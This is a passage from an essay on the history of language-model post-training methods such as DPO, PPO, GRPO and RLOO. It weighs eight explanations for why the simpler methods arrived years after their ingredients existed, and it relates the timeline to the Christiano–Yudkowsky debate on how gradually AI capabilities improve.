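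Some developers tested the alternatives before choosing. Meta found that DPO took less compute than PPO for Llama 3.1 and produced models that followed instructions better, but published no scores for the comparison. Ai2 got similar results from the two methods for Tülu 3 and chose DPO because it needed less compute. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. PPO did much worse than GRPO with the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$ but came close to it with $\lambda=1$. DeepSeek's remaining objection was that PPO requires training another large network.

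## When the ingredients existed and when the simpler methods appeared

Most of the mathematics behind these methods was old by the time developers adopted it. By 2019, researchers had published every equation that DPO needs, and some who worked on captioning and translation had been training models without a critic for three years. How long the simplifications took depends on whether one counts from the first paper that trained a language model on human comparisons with PPO, or from the time when many teams had reason to want a method that needed fewer resources.

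### The parts of DPO

DPO combines a model of human choice with a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the choice model in 1952. The formula comes from research on control and robotics. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to several earlier papers, the oldest of which is Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal's 2007 paper on reward-weighted regression. That method trains a policy on its own actions and gives more weight to those that received higher rewards.

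In November 2016, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small network on melodies, froze a copy of it, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen one. In one version of their method, the best policy has the form

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;p(a\mid s)\,e^{G(s,a)},$$

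where $p$ is the frozen network's probability for the next note and $G$ is the value of playing that note, including later rewards. This is the formula behind DPO, applied one note at a time. But the rewards came from written rules, so there were no human choices to fit, and Jaques and colleagues learned $G$ by reinforcement learning.

The choice model and the formula appeared together in September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons, took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, and gave the formula for the optimal policy. They used the formula only to check PPO. In a test where they knew the true reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the highest reward a policy could achieve at a given divergence. PPO still fell well short of that estimate after two million training samples, the number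 used in their main experiments, but much longer training closed most of the gap.

That paper therefore contained everything needed to derive a version of DPO. Its labelers chose the best of four responses, and its reward model turned scores into the probability of each choice. Write $\rho$ for the reference model, as Ziegler and colleagues do, and substitute the reward that the formula implies:

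$$P(y_b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i}e^{r(x,y_i)}}=\frac{\big(\pi^*(y_b\mid x)/\rho(y_b\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{i}\big(\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\rho(y_i\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}.$$

The partition function contributes the same factor to every term, so it cancels, as it does for pairs. A program could have trained the policy on the right-hand side directly. The derivation takes only two lines, but it is obvious only in hindsight, and Ziegler and colleagues were using the formula to evaluate PPO, not looking for a replacement.

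In May 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley came closer to the simpler methods in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. With the penalty, training moves the policy toward a target distribution, which they interpret as a Bayesian posterior with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also cite a method that trained toward such a target without reinforcement learning and got comparable results, and they doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models.

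They wrote that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood". Ziegler and colleagues had published the formula in a well-known paper 32 months earlier, but it evidently still wasn't common knowledge.

Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given and treated choosing the target and approximating it as separate problems. DPO depends on merging the two. Korbak and colleagues had asked which policy a given reward implies. Rafailov and colleagues reversed the question, working out the reward from the policy and putting the result into the preference loss. The contribution notes in the DPO paper suggest a fairly direct line from the control literature. Archit Sharma started a discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafael Rafailov derived the new loss.

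Two other groups nearly got there in the same spring. RRHF (April 2023) and Google's SLiC-HF (May 2023) both train a language model on ranked responses without PPO. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the main term of SLiC-HF's loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The term reaches zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected response's by the margin $\delta$. RRHF uses no margin and averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response. Both methods also add a term that resembles ordinary fine-tuning. Neither divides a response's probability by the reference model's, so neither has DPO's link to the RLHF objective. In practice, though, they were similar to SimPO, which a year later dropped the reference model from DPO and used an average over tokens and a margin.

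DPO appeared on 29 May 2023. It was one of three methods published within two months that used a simple loss on ranked responses, so a method of this kind would probably have appeared that year even without Rafailov and colleagues.

### Critic-free training in translation and captioning

Critic-free methods have been used in language work for longer. Williams published REINFORCE in 1992, and a 2015 method called MIXER applied it to text generation with a learned baseline.

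A year later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used a group baseline. The researchers sampled 15 translations of each sentence, scored each one's overlap with a human translation, and subtracted the mean score from each. GRPO, introduced more than seven years later, uses the same baseline but also divides by the standard deviation. The 2016 paper introduces the baseline in one sentence, as common practice.

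In Google's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the English-to-French score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 38.95 to 39.92, but slightly lowered the English-to-German score. Human raters also scored the French translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. The raters saw only 500 examples, so they could have missed a small improvement. Google's researchers doubted that the translations had really improved and left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

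Results were better in image captioning. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, sampled a caption, generated a second one by always taking the most likely word, and used the second caption's score as the baseline. This raised the best result on a public test from 104.9 to 114.7 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. One advantage they named was avoiding the difficulty of training a critic. ReMax, from 2023, uses the same baseline.

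They also tried something close to VinePPO. For each word, they completed the caption from that point without sampling and used the completed caption's score as that word's baseline. This method brought no significant gain, perhaps because captions are short.

RLOO's leave-one-out baseline also dates from 2016. Kool, van Hoof and Welling attribute it to Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020). The three had already used it in a workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), to train a network that plans short routes through a set of cities.

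*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) brought the leave-one-out baseline to image captioning. The model wrote five captions for each image, and each caption's baseline was the average score of the other four. This gave less noisy gradients than the baseline of Rennie and colleagues and raised CIDEr by 0.8 to 3.0 points on all four networks Luo tried. It was also slightly faster, since the model didn't have to write an extra caption. However, a baseline from just one other caption did slightly worse than the older method (122.1 against 122.7).

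Learned baselines remained in use over the same years. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber used an actor-critic method to train a translation model on simulated human ratings. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) mentions the mean reward of several samples as a possible baseline, but its experiments use a small learned network instead.

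When Ziegler and colleagues chose PPO in 2019, language researchers were training both with and without critics, and Luo describes the self-critical method as the standard for captioning by then. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues credited the RLOO estimator to Kool and colleagues and added evidence that it works on large pretrained models trained on human preferences. The earlier successes couldn't have shown this, because they came from much smaller networks and automatic scores.

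### Rejection sampling grew up beside PPO

Training on selected samples also has precedents outside large language models. Expert iteration, a 2017 method for board games, uses a search to find better moves than the network would play and then trains the network to imitate them. Ahmadian and colleagues point to 2018 work in translation that combined rewards with ordinary supervised losses, a technique known as bandit-to-supervised conversion.

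Researchers began selecting from large language models' samples before they began training the models on the selected ones. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues sampled many summaries and kept the best one, as a simple way to see the effect of optimizing a given score. WebGPT used the same procedure to answer questions in 2021. STaR, which trains on the selected samples, appeared in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper.

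OpenAI's own products are the clearest evidence that this simplification could have come earlier. The company sold models trained with FeedME, its form of rejection sampling, before it released a PPO model in the same series.

### The delay from three starting points

The table shows how many months after the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper and the release of ChatGPT each method appeared. A minus sign means the method came first.

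| Method | First appeared | From Ziegler and colleagues (September 2019) | From InstructGPT (March 2022) | From ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a reward model | September 2020 | 12 | −18 | −26 |
| STaR | March 2022 | 30 | 0 | −8 |
| RAFT | April 2023 | 43 | 13 | 5 |
| DPO | May 2023 | 44 | 14 | 6 |
| ReMax | October 2023 | 49 | 19 | 11 |
| RLOO for language models, GRPO | February 2024 | 53 | 23 | 15 |

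Counting from 2019, DPO and critic-free training came years after companies had built and funded the complicated pipelines. DPO took almost four years to appear, and the critic-free methods RLOO and GRPO took almost four and a half.

The statement is much less true if one counts from the start of heavy spending. Companies rarely publish what they spend on post-training, so ChatGPT's release has to stand in for that date. DPO appeared six months later, hardly longer than a research project takes from idea to paper. The statement is wrong for rejection sampling, since STaR and FeedME both preceded ChatGPT. Even the 30 months from Ziegler and colleagues to STaR exaggerate the wait, because STaR was a method for reasoning problems and was not intended to simplify RLHF.

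The number of people working on the problem matters here, and Lambert's lecture *Life after DPO* (2024) gives a rough indication of it. Its dated history of openly released chat models begins with Alpaca in March 2023, followed within a month by Vicuna, Koala and Dolly. StableVicuna, the first open model trained with PPO on human preferences, came at the end of April, one month before DPO. Including these five, Lambert names ten fine-tuned models from March to October 2023 before reaching the first successful DPO model. The list is a selection for a lecture and omits closed laboratories, which had been at work for longer, but it is consistent with few teams outside those laboratories having any pipeline to simplify before 2023.

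A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose five teams worked on RLHF for language models during the 38 months before ChatGPT, and fifty during the next six months. That would be 190 team-months of work before ChatGPT and 300 after. Most of the work before DPO would then have happened in the last six months, so the 44 calendar months would be a poor measure of the effort that came before it.

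This reasoning explains less well why the critic took so long to drop. RLOO and GRPO arrived 15 months after ChatGPT, when many teams were already struggling with PPO. ReMax arrived after 11 months, but that is still nearly twice as long as DPO took, even though DPO required a new derivation and a critic-free method could have been copied from an earlier captioning paper.

### From publication to use

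In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert recalls that when DPO came out, many groups were failing to reproduce RLHF, and most openly released "aligned" models had received only supervised fine-tuning. People then took until about autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work.

Zephyr supplied both the learning rate and the data in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper. Its developers used a learning rate of about $5\times10^{-7}$, which Lambert calls weirdly low and which has since become standard. Their GPT-4-scored answers came from UltraFeedback. The paper describing that dataset appeared only that month, so at least part of the delay was due to missing data rather than to people overlooking the method. Tülu 2 followed in November.

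GRPO spread more slowly outside DeepSeek, which invented it. DeepSeek used it in DeepSeek-V2 three months after the first GRPO paper. Alibaba used it in Qwen2.5, which it released seven months after the paper and described in a technical report three months later. GRPO became the usual choice for reasoning models only after DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, eleven months after the paper. Ai2, for instance, replaced PPO with GRPO in its Tülu recipe the month after R1.

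Every interval in the table is longer when measured to a method's adoption instead of its first appearance. Zephyr used DPO 49 months after the first paper and 11 months after ChatGPT. R1 used GRPO 64 months after the first paper and 26 months after ChatGPT. Critic-free training therefore became the norm for reasoning models only after more than two years of heavy spending, even though Google had subtracted a group's mean reward in 2016.

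## Explanations for the delay

There are at least eight possible explanations for why these simplifications took so long, and each would leave a different trace.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were right |
|---|---|
| The first teams brought PPO with them | Early pipelines use the algorithm their builders already knew |
| Simple methods need strong models | They fail on weak models and start to work on strong ones |
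| Cheap samples and checkable rewards came late | Simple methods appear soon after these do |
| Few people worked on the problem | Several simplifications appear at once when more people arrive |
| Rich laboratories did not need to save memory | Groups with little hardware invent the simpler methods |
| Simple ideas take long to make work | There are long gaps between publication and use |
| Laboratories knew and did not publish | Companies later disclose that they used the methods early |
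| The simpler methods were not clearly better | Careful experiments find small or mixed differences |

Several of these can be true together, and some explain a method's adoption better than its invention.

### PPO came with the people who built the pipelines

John Schulman, the PPO paper's first author, co-founded OpenAI and helped with the reinforcement-learning software and training details for InstructGPT. In a 2022 interview, the host of the podcast TalkRL found it amazing that people were still using PPO in close to its original form, and Schulman agreed that they "pretty much" were.

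PPO was once the simpler option, replacing Schulman's earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, which was awkward to use with a single network acting as both policy and critic. According to Buteau, in *Lessons from John Schulman*, OpenAI made PPO its default because it performed well and was easier to implement and tune. A team already using PPO for robots and games had no obvious reason to look for an even simpler method when it began working on language models.

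Ahmadian and colleagues think PPO then became the standard elsewhere because the founding papers on RLHF had used it. Laboratories with other habits used other algorithms. DeepMind trained Sparrow with A2C, and Google used versions of REINFORCE. This is consistent with laboratories choosing the methods they knew, so familiarity is a good explanation of why the first pipelines had a critic. It explains less well why the critic stayed, since OpenAI also tested and sold models trained without PPO.

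Schulman's interview suggests a subtler reason, which is that he already saw PPO as the simple option. He said that his team made only small changes to very good pretrained models, and that answering a question is a one-step problem, with one response and one reward. He used these two observations to explain why a plain online algorithm, by which he meant PPO, was enough. The more complicated alternative was to learn a Q function, which predicts the reward that will follow each possible action. He expected to need something like it once models held long conversations or dealt with systems that are hard to simulate. More than a year later, Ahmadian and colleagues used the same two observations to argue against PPO.

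In 2022, the inventor of PPO had the premises for dropping the critic, but he drew a different conclusion because he was comparing PPO with something harder.

### Strong models and discouraging results

Ahmadian and colleagues list seven papers from 2016 to 2022 that reported trouble with REINFORCE on language, and attribute the trouble to weak starting models. Anyone who read that literature in 2021 had some reason to keep the critic.

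Another OpenAI project shows that an idea can be impractical until models improve. World of Bits tried to train agents to use a web browser from screen pixels. Schulman recalled on TalkRL that it was much too early and that OpenAI set it aside for a few years. OpenAI returned to the idea with WebGPT once language models could work with the text of web pages.

This explanation is less convincing for REINFORCE. Critic-free training had already improved image captions in 2016, with networks far smaller than GPT-2. Those networks had first been trained on human captions, so a decent starting model was probably enough, and GPT-2 was available in 2019. The explanation fits DPO even less well. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-J for two of their three tasks, and both models existed by 2021. Their comparison data for summarization came from OpenAI's 2020 project. With human judges in place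 of GPT-4, a team could have done most of the same work two years earlier.

The bad reputation of REINFORCE may still explain why DPO came before critic-free methods that needed no new derivation. Ahmadian and colleagues complain that researchers who disliked PPO abandoned reinforcement learning without asking whether a simpler version would work. That was a natural mistake if they believed REINFORCE could not work on text. But this explanation is inferred from published papers, and Schulman did not mention noise as a reason for staying with PPO.

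### Samples and checkable rewards

The compute needed for sampling is unlikely to explain the delay, even though a group baseline needs several responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt, spread over the training run. If they had sampled those eight together, they would have had a leave-one-out baseline without generating any extra responses. Each batch of 512 would have covered only 64 prompts, which might have reduced variety. But RLOO did well with just two responses per prompt, and Google had already sampled 15 translations per sentence in 2016.

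Checkable rewards also existed too early to explain much of the delay. Translation and captioning had automatic scores in 2016, and STaR checked its answers with a program in March 2022. DeepSeek's first GRPO model did not use a checker for its reward.

Checkable rewards probably helped GRPO spread. When a program supplies the score and there is no KL penalty, training needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. The policy is then the only large network, and adding a critic of the same size doubles the memory. In the full RLHF pipeline, the critic was one of four large networks, so removing it saved a smaller share of the memory.

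### Why reinforcement learning for reasoning came late

The delay in developing reasoning models is a larger example of the same puzzle, and it is hard to attribute to a missing idea. By 2022, developers had the training code from RLHF and knew that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. Several companies could have paid to try training a reasoning model. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later and did not need elaborate search.

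Earlier models may have been too weak. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard, 26% of groups of eight attempts would contain no right answer, and such groups provide no training signal for GRPO. For a model that solves 1% of problems, the figure would be 92%. But developers can choose easier problems for weaker models, and Zelikman and colleagues got large gains this way with a 6-billion-parameter model. Weakness would therefore have limited the method without ruling it out.

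The simple approach may also have looked less promising than the alternatives. DeepSeek tried scoring each reasoning step and searching over partial solutions, and reported that both failed. A team that expected search to be essential would have spent its time on search. Silent bugs are common in this kind of code, so a team whose first attempt at the simple method failed would have struggled to tell whether the idea or the code was at fault.

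In 2023, companies were also racing to turn chat models into products. When there is a deadline, a pipeline that already works is the safe choice, especially if a failed full-scale run costs millions of dollars.

These explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for any of them. The claim about weak models, at least, could be tested by training an open model from 2022 with today's recipes.

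### How many people worked on the problem, and with what hardware

Four groups published simpler ways to train on preferences in April and May 2023: RAFT, RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO. The most likely reason they appeared so close together is that many more people had started looking for such methods. More capable open models came out at about the same time, so the effect of having more people is hard to separate from the effect of having better models, though DPO's experiments show that older models would have been good enough to start with.

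Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, took DPO as a sign that the field was still young. In a newsletter titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, he argued that if researchers can still replace such a basic building block, much innovation lies ahead.

Even the people who worked on RLHF before 2023 had other things to improve. Schulman told TalkRL that the quality of the preference data often matters more than details of the algorithm. For WebGPT, a labeler might spend half an hour comparing two answers, but training used only the final choice between them. The team also collected ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but gained little from using them. Schulman called this frustrating, and said that using only the final choice "seems kind of dumb" but was hard to beat. By his account, researchers at OpenAI were trying to get more information from each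 human judgment rather than reduce the compute the optimizer needed.

DPO probably appeared when it did because many more researchers had begun working in the field. This explains the timing of the critic's removal less well, since most teams kept the critic for another year after those researchers arrived.

The hardware explanation fits DPO too. The paper came from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub Network, and Ng cited it as proof that universities could still do important research on language models. One server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 GB of memory. With the same byte counts as before, and ignoring activations, it can hold the full pipeline of four equal networks for models of up to about 18 billion parameters. The limit rises to 32 billion without a critic and to about 36 billion with DPO. The choice of method can therefore determine which models a university group can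 study. OpenAI's critic was small compared with its largest policy, so dropping it would have saved almost no memory.

But most of the other inventors do not fit this explanation, because they were companies, which evidently also like to save resources. The paper that brought RLOO to language models came from Cohere, which sells such models. DeepSeek developed GRPO, Google developed SLiC-HF, and OpenAI was selling models trained with rejection sampling in 2022.

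OpenAI may have differed from other teams more in expertise than in memory. Ahmadian and colleagues say that tuning PPO takes "niche expertise", and OpenAI employed PPO's inventor. Its researchers would have felt less of the frustration that drove other teams to look for a replacement.

### The work that follows a simple idea

A simple method can still take months to make useful. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) is a rare first-hand account of this process for delta learning, a method used in Olmo 3.

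In early 2025, researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that scored 76.0% on grade-school mathematics. Fine-tuning it on answers from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model lowered the score to 70.3%, and using answers from a 1-billion-parameter model lowered it to 46.4%. Training it with DPO on pairs of the two models' answers raised the score to 81.5%. The existing recipe for preference data had used 22 strong models and GPT-4o as a judge, while the new one could use two small models and assume that the larger one's answer was better.

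Between the research paper and the release of Olmo 3 near the end of the year, Geng and Lambert ran into problems they had had no reason to study for the paper. The model identified itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. It did better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make things up more often in use, which they traced to a length-related bias. The mix of prompts also mattered in ways they could not easily predict.

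The order of training stages also caused trouble. A research paper usually treats preference training as a separate stage, but at a developer, other people are changing the earlier stages at the same time. Geng and Lambert found that the supervised model with the lower test score could become much better than the other after DPO, so a team that chose by test score would have picked the wrong one. There were also problems with the training loss at full scale, and fixing them meant changing how the GPUs communicated and how the software split the model among them.

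They ended up with a more complicated method than they started with. They kept a judge and a pool of models, made sure the pool included weak ones, used the worst answer as the rejected one, and added pairs built from the size rule.

Lambert recalls that researchers didn't find the right learning rate and data for DPO until the autumn of 2023, which fits the same pattern. Together these accounts are strong evidence about the delay between a paper and a released model, but they can't explain why nobody wrote the DPO paper in 2020.

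### What laboratories may have known

OpenAI is confirmed to have used a simpler method, FeedME, while outsiders assumed it used PPO, and there may have been other such cases. According to Buteau, Schulman has also described post-training as depending on hard-won and partly tacit knowledge inside an organization, and such knowledge may never appear in a paper.

The available testimony suggests that OpenAI, at least, was not already using DPO or critic-free training privately in 2022. Schulman, the inventor of PPO, knew what his colleagues were running that year and agreed that it was still PPO. He also said that methods that turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning had done worse on the problems where he and his colleagues had tested them. One such method is the decision transformer, which learns to predict the actions that lead to a given reward. Schulman could have been discreet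 about unpublished work, but if OpenAI had replaced PPO, it would have had little need for him to say that it hadn't.

Google is harder to judge, since its researchers had used group baselines in 2016 and its later language models used variants of REINFORCE. Some of what looks like rediscovery in 2024 may have been routine at Google. Secrecy is also hard to refute as an explanation, because outsiders would see silence whether or not a laboratory had anything to hide.

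### How much anyone was missing

The delay is less surprising given that, in careful comparisons, the simpler methods mostly did not produce much better models. Well-tuned PPO beat DPO in 2024, and a repaired critic did about as well as a group baseline in mathematics. The larger differences came from fresh samples, better data and tuning. If someone at OpenAI had derived DPO in 2020 and tried it on the company's own preference comparisons, they might well have found it slightly worse than PPO, which Schulman was there to help tune, and abandoned it.

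This explanation has the best experimental support of the eight, but that support covers only quality. The savings in memory and effort were real, and DPO made preference training possible for small teams. Ng noted that Mistral was already using DPO for Mixtral within months of the paper. A developer that didn't need better models could still have wanted to train its models with less money and effort.

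### Do money and competition use up the easy gains?

These cases bear on an older disagreement about how well a research field finds its own improvements. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about it while debating whether AI would become powerful gradually or in a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, co-wrote the 2019 paper on preference training and the InstructGPT paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

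Christiano argues that where many well-funded teams compete, they "have picked the low hanging fruit". A team may struggle until it learns some crucial trick, but the leading projects already know it, so the best results in the field rarely improve suddenly. He said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it worked. He also predicted that things people have spent little money on are easier to improve. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, Christiano said he thought such rapid progress was possible because there had been "extremely little investment" in the game.

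Yudkowsky replied that investment does not cover a field evenly. In his view, important advances often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", as when the Wright brothers built an airplane while most spending on transport went elsewhere. He used the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for things that people could know but few do, and said Christiano was imagining a world without any. He accepted that some industries come close to this, such as chipmaking, where many competitors make small improvements year after year, but he did not think one could assume that AI would be like that.

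The history of post-training can support Christiano's view quite well. Until ChatGPT, post-training was a small area with few teams, much like computer Go. Once money arrived, DPO took six months to appear and had close rivals. The best-funded developer would have saved little memory by dropping the critic and was already selling models trained by a simpler method. No simplification made the leading models suddenly better. The newcomers found cheaper ways to get similar results, which hardly anyone had looked for before.

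The same dates can also support Yudkowsky's side. DPO needed no new money, because the formula and the choice model were already in one well-known paper, co-written by Christiano. OpenAI, Google and DeepMind spent heavily on AI throughout the 44 months between that paper and DPO, but nobody published the two-line substitution. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues still found that few people understood why the KL penalty was there. Post-training had plenty of money and attention after ChatGPT, yet another 15 months passed before RLOO and GRPO brought an eight-year-old kind of baseline back to language models.

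The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a field. AI as a whole had a great deal of funding and still missed an easy saving, but hardly any of that money went to optimizers for preference training. Defining the field this narrowly makes Christiano's argument hard to refute, because any area where someone finds an easy gain can be called neglected.

The delay in removing the critic is the better test because it continued after the money had arrived, and it counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favor. But removing the critic mainly reduced the resources needed for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's point that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once one knows what to plot. Here the answer depends on that choice, since a plot of the best chat models' quality would show no jump in May 2023, while a plot of the memory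 needed for preference training would show it falling by half in a day.

DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO once $\lambda$ was set to 1, so R1-Zero's huge gain in quality came mostly from checkable rewards, a strong base model and a long training run. Removing the critic reduced the computing resources needed. Reasoning models would be Yudkowsky's strongest example if the same approach could have worked in 2022, because the field would have missed a gain in quality much more valuable than saving memory. Whether it could have worked depends on how much the weaker models of the time would have learned from it.

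Selection bias also weakens both readings. DPO, RLOO and GRPO are famous because they worked. The supervised methods that Schulman's colleagues tested also looked simple and promising, but they did worse. To estimate how many easy gains a field overlooks, we would need to know how many equally simple ideas researchers tried and abandoned, and they seldom publish those.
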